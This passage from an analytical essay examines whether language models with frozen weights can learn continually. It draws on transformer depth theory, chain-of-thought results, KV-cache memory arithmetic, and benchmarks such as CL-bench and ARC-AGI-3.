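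The qualifier "every length" matters, because nobody needs to follow an infinite list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate that 32 layers are enough for sequences of up to 107 steps, and 80 layers for about 440,000. Every four extra layers therefore double the length, so the 64 layers of the larger Olmo 3 would be enough for roughly 27,000 steps. These figures assume ideal weights, but in the paper's experiments, the depth that networks needed to learn such tasks also grew with length at about the predicted rate.

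So whether scale could have solved the problem depends on what someone scales.

| What the developer increases | What a list of n swaps requires, if the usual conjectures hold |
|---|---|
| Layers | A number proportional to log n |
| Width of each layer, with depth fixed | More than any polynomial in n |
| Written steps before the answer | More than a multiple of log n; a number proportional to n is enough |
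| Training data and training time for the same network | No amount is enough once the list is long enough |

Pretraining scale covers data, compute and the number of weights, and a developer can use extra weights to make a model deeper or wider. Depending on that choice, a bigger model may follow much longer lists or barely longer ones. Writing out steps requires no extra pretraining but makes each answer slower and more expensive.

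"Scaling" can also mean more reinforcement learning. Patel thinks people use the prestige of pretraining to justify forecasts about reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the loss falls predictably as compute grows over several orders of magnitude, but he knows of no well-fitted public trend for reinforcement learning on checkable answers. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a gain comparable to one GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord inferred this from a few published charts for one family of models, so it is a rough guess.

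Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says that developers have spent billions of dollars paying doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and model answers for exactly the skills that benchmarks test. Some of the improvement credited to scale may therefore have come from those experts' work.

### Writing the positions down

The transformer can get around the limit by writing out intermediate results, called a chain of thought. For card E and the three swaps above, it writes 5, then 3, then 3, the card's position after each swap. Each new position depends only on the previous position and the next swap, so computing it takes a few layers at most. The number then becomes part of the input, and the next pass starts from the first layer again.

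Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a model can carry out more consecutive steps as it writes more tokens, whereas a model that answers at once is limited by its depth. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that with a chain of thought, one or two layers are enough to track a sequence of rearrangements of any fixed set of objects. A two-layer network that writes out its steps can therefore track a sequence that is too long for a thousand-layer network answering at once.

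What a model can compute depends on how many steps it writes out. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) measures this number against the length n of the input. If the steps grow only like log n, the model gains little. If they grow in proportion to n, it can simulate any machine with a fixed, finite number of states, which covers the card example. If they can grow like any polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Running a large model for that many steps would probably take too much computation to be practical. The proofs use a slightly idealised transformer and don't cover training.

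Li and colleagues did test training. They trained small transformers to work out the result of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing among five answers. With written steps, the networks solved the task well. A third group was trained to predict the same intermediate results as extra answers, but could not write them down and read them back. This group did not solve the task well, so the benefit did not come just from training on the intermediate results.

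What a model writes before its answer also matters. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. The dots gave it more tokens but no intermediate results to build on.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, people designed the written steps. A model facing an unfamiliar problem has to choose its own steps, and developers trained models to do this through reinforcement learning, as in the last stage of Olmo 3's training. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made long chains of thought a standard way of using more computation on a question. Developers overcame the barrier by changing both how they ran the models and how they trained them.

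*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, gives some idea of how much written reasoning added. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. For each model, they estimated how long a person would take to answer a question that the model gets right half the time. This time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly every year. The comparable figure for software tasks, with written reasoning allowed, doubled about every six months. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues say most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning.

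The yearly figure is uncertain because the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, and a language model supplied the human times for some benchmarks. But single-pass performance did keep improving, so ordinary progress was raising the limit on what a model could do in a single pass, even while written reasoning let models work around that limit. The improvement can't all be attributed to pretraining scale, since much else about the models changed between 2019 and 2026.

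The reasoning case weakens the claim that continual learning is unique. No value of θ could give a model the ability when it was run in the usual way, partly because of how developers trained such models, but developers found a way to supply it within a few years. The case doesn't support Lambert, though, because scale alone was not enough. It fits Amodei's more modest comparison, which allowed for a change of method.

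### Today's list and tomorrow's

A defender of the frozen-weights argument can reply that chain of thought did nothing to address continual learning, because the weights stayed fixed and the written steps disappeared at the end of the session. A model that follows ten thousand swaps in one session is no better at following them in the next.

The mathematics supports this reply. Li and colleagues define a problem as a mapping from a sequence of inputs to an answer, and Kolaitis and Sengupta describe weights that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. Both accounts concern what a system can do with one input, however many passes it takes. Continual learning concerns whether the system does better on day 200 because of what happened on the days before. The first step therefore holds for reasoning if it is revised to say that earlier barriers concerned what a system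 could do within one session.

The drawback of this revision is that the argument is no longer about weights. In this version, continual learning is different because something useful has to survive from one session to the next. It may not survive, either because the weights are frozen or because the software clears the context. If someone stops the card problem halfway, saves the note "E is third" and gives the model the rest of the list the next morning, the model can finish correctly with the same θ. The note is enough because E's current position is all that matters to E from the earlier swaps. The defender needs to show that the lessons of a job can't be saved in the same way.

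The reasoning case also counts against the view that only new weights can help after release. The single-pass limit applied to all values of θ, but a model can get past it during use by writing text and reading it back, with no change to θ. Models learned to do this well through reinforcement learning, but that training happened before release.

### Patel's gradual forecast

Patel, whose complaint started the dispute, expects continual learning to be solved gradually. In his December 2025 essay, he compares it to in-context learning. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, but it wasn't solved then, and models are still getting better at understanding what is in the context and at handling more of it. He expects similar progress in continual learning, so he thinks it will take years to get from a first version to the human level.

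By 2030, he thinks, developers will have made significant progress on continual learning and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars. But he expects that models still won't have automated all knowledge work, and that he will be naming other things they lack. He defends this goalpost-moving. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he says, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concludes that his idea of what such work requires was too narrow. On this view, the fact that past barriers were overcome is good evidence that the next one will be too, but it does little to show that no others remain.

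He also doesn't expect whichever developer first makes progress on continual learning to dominate the market. He expects users to be able to tell roughly how the feature works, and rivals to copy it and improve on it slightly.

A gradual forecast is hard to reconcile with an argument in which the weights either change or don't. An assistant can remember more of Monday's corrections each year, and apply them to more kinds of work, with no single point at which it starts learning. But Patel compares continual learning with in-context learning only in pace, and doesn't claim that the cause will be the same. GPT-3's in-context learning came from making a model much larger and training it in the usual way, whereas he expects that some lab will first have to figure out how to do continual learning.

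## Whether context and notes can replace months of weight change

If a model with fixed weights could keep its experience in the context window, or in notes that it reads later, laboratories would have less to figure out. Amodei's case for long contexts relies on this possibility. But six months in a job produce a lot of experience, and a transformer needs memory for every token it keeps in its context.

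### The price of a token in context

Each new token adds a fixed number of bytes to the KV cache. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing*, a storage company's technical guide, has the formula:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × sets of keys and values per layer × numbers in each key × bytes per number

The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number. Keys and values take separate space, which doubles the total, so each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. A million tokens would take about 328 gigabytes. The weights take 140 gigabytes at the same precision, according to Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026). The million tokens are hypothetical because the model's window holds 128,000, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted of the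 Llama 3.3 release.

A large cache is also slow to use. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, explained to Patel that to produce each token, the hardware has to fetch the weights and the whole cache of every user in the batch. Beyond about 427,000 tokens, one user's Llama cache takes more memory than a private copy of the entire model would. Developers froze weights partly because sharing one copy among users saves memory, and very long contexts use up that saving.

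In a late-2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, Patel compared the cache with what the weights retain from training. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the calculation is:

- Weights: 70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.07 bits per token
- Cache: 327,680 bytes × 8 ≈ 2.6 million bits per token

The second figure is about 35 million times the first. Patel wondered whether this was why models seem most intelligent when working with something in context. Karpathy agreed it was relevant. He called the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training text and compared the cache to working memory. A model asked about a book from memory is often roughly right, but its answers are much better when the chapter is in its context.

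The 35-million-fold ratio compares storage per token, not how much a model learns from each one. The model computes the cache from the text and its fixed weights, so the same text always produces the same cache. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so at most about 17 of the 2.6 million bits are new information. The rest restate that information in a form that later layers can use. The figure for the weights is an average over a huge and repetitive collection. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that the compression is so dramatic, since most tokens contain little information. The comparison does show that a context can preserve the exact wording of Monday's corrections, using a lot of memory per token, while training on trillions of tokens has to discard nearly all such detail.

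Designers can shrink the cache by reducing any factor in the formula. Llama 3 already does this by having 64 sets of queries share 8 sets of keys and values. Storing each number in 8 bits would halve the total. The larger Olmo 3 limits most of its layers to recent tokens, so a model with its dimensions would need about 66 gigabytes for a million tokens, a fifth of Llama's figure. However, only 16 of the 64 layers could still attend directly to Monday's drafts. Karpathy also mentioned sparse attention, which DeepSeek had just adopted. Each token attends to only a selection of the earlier ones, which mainly reduces cache reads and arithmetic. Other researchers have compressed a finished cache into fewer keys and values. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* mentions that researchers have sometimes combined compressed caches from separate collections of documents.

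### Six months of work, counted in tokens

How much context a job would need depends on what the software records. Epoch AI, a research institute, assumes that a model processing screen recordings takes in two images a second, at 250 tokens each. At that rate, a million tokens cover about half an hour of recording, ten million cover nearly six hours, and ten billion cover about eight months.

Those eight months count every hour, day and night. Someone who works eight hours a day would need almost three years to fill ten billion tokens, so under Epoch AI's assumptions, a long context covers more working time than the headline figure suggests. Six months of ordinary working days, about 1,000 hours, would take up 1.8 billion tokens.

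Text and speech take far less. Epoch AI assumes a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and spends six hours thinking at talking speed (125 words a minute), which adds 60,000. Rounding the total up to 100,000 a day gives about 35 million tokens a year, or 18 million in six months.

| Experience to keep | Tokens | Cache with Llama 3 70B's design | Cache with Olmo 3's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days of text and speech, or half an hour of screen | 1 million | 328 gigabytes | 66 gigabytes |
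| Six months of text and speech | 18 million | 5.9 terabytes | 1.2 terabytes |
| Six months of screen recordings in working hours | 1.8 billion | 590 terabytes | 118 terabytes |

By this count, a window of one or two million tokens already covers a week or two of a job that consists of reading, writing and talking. The same window covers at most an hour for Patel's video editor, because she has to watch video. Epoch AI wrote that context lengths had been growing 30-fold a year. But the longest window it mentioned in a released model was Gemini 2.5 Pro's million tokens, and Transformer puts today's longest at one to two million, which is hardly more. Google had a version of an earlier Gemini with a ten-million-token window but decided not to release it because of the cost.

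The table is based on keeping everything in the context at once, which an assistant with external memory doesn't need to do. As plain text, 18 million tokens take up less than 100 megabytes, and a laptop could store a lifetime of such text. The assistant could search the record and load only the relevant pages. But it would have to identify those pages, and a lesson spread over forty conversations might not appear on any single page. Epoch AI suggests that a model could use idle hours to review recent work and write out the connections, which would give it something far more useful to load later than a transcript.

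Limited space in the context window is only part of the problem. Epoch AI points to Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a small vending-machine business. Models sometimes start behaving erratically and lose large sums well before their context windows are full. Users also find that a model can keep returning to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, until the users give up and start a new one.

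### The law of a country that doesn't exist

Byrnes imagined giving a model a textbook on a science it had never seen. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests something similar on a much smaller scale. Experts for the Tencent and Fudan University team wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that a model is very unlikely to have seen in training. Some contexts are invented, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country. Others alter real material or come from obscure specialities. Each context has several tasks and contains everything needed to do them. There are 1,899 tasks in all. The inputs average 10,400 tokens, about a tenth of a working day's worth at Epoch AI's rate.

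The ten models did not learn reliably from the context: they solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the context, the rate fell below 1%, so the models had mostly learned what they got right from it, with no change to their weights.

A model can score low despite having understood most of the material, because it gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve about 25% of tasks of that size. This is only an illustration, because real errors come in clusters. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan a drone delivery from the manual of an invented system. It correctly refused to call a function that the manual didn't contain, but an employer would still be unhappy with its plan, because the plan omitted an airspace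 request that the manual required.

For a long job, two of the detailed results matter more than the average. Scores dropped as inputs got longer, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 percentage points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. Models also did worst, at 11.8%, when they had to infer an unwritten rule from data or work it out inside a simulated environment. The editor wants this kind of learning from her assistant, because nobody can give it a full rule for telling a hedge from a tic. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its overall score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

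Methods for arranging the context have not helped much so far. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) finds that twelve existing methods give limited gains over putting the whole text in the prompt. It also finds that the text explicitly states 71.6% of the requirements for a good answer. The models were overlooking or misapplying requirements they had been given.

The CL-bench results cover models from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Dou and colleagues take the results as a sign that models have an early form of the ability to learn from context, and they propose training models on material that requires it. If that works, developers will have improved how models learn after release by changing how they are trained beforehand.

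### Femps, glons and celebrities

CL-bench doesn't measure whether updating the weights would have worked better. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, taught Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts in two ways. They fine-tuned the model on the facts in one condition, and in the other they put the facts in its context and left its weights unchanged.

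A typical fact was "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test checked whether the model chose "glon are less dangerous than femp", which follows from the original sentence, over the opposite. The model did better with the facts in context than after fine-tuning. The gap was much wider for a set of fictional celebrities. When the training text always gave the name before the description, the fine-tuned model scored close to zero at producing the name from the description, while the model with the same text in context scored nearly perfectly.

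The team then built a larger dataset of 110 categories of animals and objects, keeping the real relations between them but replacing the words with nonsense, so that a dog became a grud and a mammal an abme. Learning in context again had the advantage for reversals and combining two facts into a third. It hardly helped with the hardest questions, in which the model was given only the larger category something belonged to and had to infer all its other properties.

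This is direct evidence against the assumption that knowledge in the weights is real learning and knowledge in the context is an inferior substitute. In these tests, the frozen model could do more with knowledge in its context than a model could with knowledge trained into its weights. But for the largest collections, the team put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because the model performed worse as the context grew. If the average document had a dozen sentences of fifteen tokens each, that eighth was about 50,000 tokens, or half a day's reading and thinking. The tests therefore show an advantage for context only when everything important fits in it.

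Lampinen and colleagues also gave a model the training set in context, asked it to write out what followed from the facts, and added those inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set beat plain fine-tuning and, in many cases, in-context learning. For an assistant that has to last six months, combining in-context inference with fine-tuning looks more promising than either method alone, but it changes θ.

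### Games without instructions

An assistant at work also has to choose what to try. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with simple two-dimensional games that come with no stated rules or goal. The player has to try actions, notice what happens, and work out how to win. People can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players, so a model that eventually wins by acting at random still scores low.

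Frontier models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 until recently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports scores of 0.4% for the company's GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

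The two figures come from different harnesses, meaning the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. In the Standard harness, the model chooses what to write in its notes and carries those notes through the game. In the Provider Adapter harness, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and compacts the conversation when it gets long. Neither changes the weights. The headline figures also differ in how much reasoning the model was allowed, so the fair comparison is along a row:

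| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Within each row, ARC Prize tested the same model on the same private games. Keeping the reasoning raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. It also made the runs cheaper, because the model didn't have to work out its conclusions again after every move.

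OpenAI had run a similar comparison on GPT-5.6 Sol in July, using the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and its own brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, against an estimated 48% for the average human tester. OpenAI reports that each change helped but gives only their combined score. It was also testing its own product on a benchmark where that product had done badly. ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with this finding, which makes it easier to believe.

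These results are the closest thing to a controlled test of how a frozen model's memory affects its learning, and the effect is very large. They also bear on two of Patel's complaints. In his saxophone example, the students fail because brief notes leave out what the last student understood, and the Standard harness results suggest that this loss is real. He also expected compressed summaries to be brittle outside software engineering, but here a model relied on compaction in strange puzzle games and finished almost all of them.

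The notes had changed too. Astra invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a sequence of moves for two coloured mechanisms. In a separate harness that let it run code, it wrote programs instead. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. Byrnes argued that a model has to read its own explanations with the same fixed layers each time. A program partly avoids this problem, because the computer runs it and the model only has to read the result. This works when someone can state the rules exactly, as with a guard's patrol. It is hard to see how a program could recognise a hedge unless it were another language model.

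Memory tools don't guarantee any of this. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists two entries from May 2026 that had persistent memory and could run code or build an executable model of the game. One scored 38.1% on the public games and the other 5.2%.

ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games in a ninety-minute session, so a game takes a person roughly ten minutes. The rules of a game never change, and what a model works out in one game doesn't carry over to the next. ARC Prize warns that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A near-perfect score is strong evidence that a model with frozen weights can learn a short, unfamiliar task, which many people doubted a year earlier, but it is almost no evidence of how the model would do in the second month of a job.

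### Zero for long-term memory

Some researchers would not accept a long context as memory even if it lasted for weeks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, following a theory that psychologists developed from a century of mental tests. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, but both it and GPT-4 scored zero on long-term memory storage, "the ability to stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences".

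The examples are everyday tasks, such as recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to match a standard that came up earlier in the week. On Tuesday morning, the editor's assistant would fail the item that the paper calls personalization adherence, which requires a system to connect a person's corrections with the right setting and keep applying them without a reminder.

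Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of huge context windows in place of long-term memory a "contortion", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. They object that it is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails to scale to work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They similarly argue that retrieval, which fetches facts from a database, is no substitute for a memory that integrates experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory could be, for example, a LoRA adapter that keeps adjusting the weights.

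This rule should be clearer about whether it judges ability or mechanism. The test items are about ability, and an assistant with a notes file could pass several of them, such as remembering a grocery list. The objections about cost and scaling are also about ability, and better engineering could make them obsolete. But Hendrycks and colleagues also say that they want to test the underlying abilities rather than tasks a system might solve by "compensatory strategies", which excludes a method because of how it works. That exclusion is reasonable in a memory test for people, who aren't allowed to bring a notebook, but it is a poor guide to whether the assistant can do the job, since the editor doesn't mind where it keeps her corrections. Hendrycks and colleagues don't insist on new weights either, and say only that a long-term memory might take that form.

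Evidence could settle the part of their argument about days and weeks, and the answer probably depends on the job. By Epoch AI's figures, a million tokens hold ten days of text and speech but only half an hour of screen recording. CL-bench suggests that models start to lose information long before a context window of that size is full, even when all the material is about one subject.

### When the second month should be easier than the first

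An assistant could retain all its information and still not learn the way a person does over months. In his 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen says language models are weakest at cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns a new one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Despite training on vast numbers of related tasks, language models still can't learn a new field as efficiently as one might hope.

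ARC-AGI-3 tests cumulative learning a little, because later levels of a game build on earlier ones, as Astra's growing set of maze programs shows. CL-bench has tasks that depend on previous answers. But none of these experiments follows a frozen model long enough to show whether a hundred days of notes would make new material easier for it to learn or only add to what it has to read.

Lampinen sees no general way to carry what a model learned in one context into the next. Notes, retrieved documents and compressed caches all help, but a context can hold only so many of them. He adds that developers can't distil every context into the weights either. Updating weights may be getting easier, though. He cites findings that wider networks forget less, and that pretraining protects larger models more strongly against forgetting. These findings conflict with the evidence Transformer mentions that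 larger models forget more.

Lampinen thinks existing pieces may be enough if developers combine them in a model that writes notes, retrieves them when needed, and later trains on them. The obstacles would then be mostly practical, such as the cost of updating weights often or separately for each user. Alternatively, something deeper may have to change. Developers have put a hard boundary between context and weights. Brains also have several kinds of memory, but these overlap in time, and changes in the connections between neurons can last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime. Lampinen adds that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal, since a model might make discoveries in mathematics even if it learns a new field more slowly than a mathematician does.

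Patel put a more hopeful idea to Karpathy, without endorsing it. Pretraining produced in-context learning because earlier text helps to predict later text. If developers used reinforcement learning across many sessions, and rewarded what a model saved in the first session when it led to success in the last, the model might learn to keep useful notes in the same way. Karpathy wasn't convinced, saying that models always restart with an empty context window, whereas people seem to move the day's experience into the brain's weights during sleep. He thought language models lacked an equivalent.

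Trying this will also be slow. Epoch AI points out that when a single run lasts weeks or months, researchers must wait that long to learn whether a new method works. Noam Brown of OpenAI has said that experiments already become much harder when a model takes three hours to respond. A developer could shorten the wait by simulating six months of transcripts in an afternoon, but would first need a simulated editor whose preferences develop over those months as a real editor's do.
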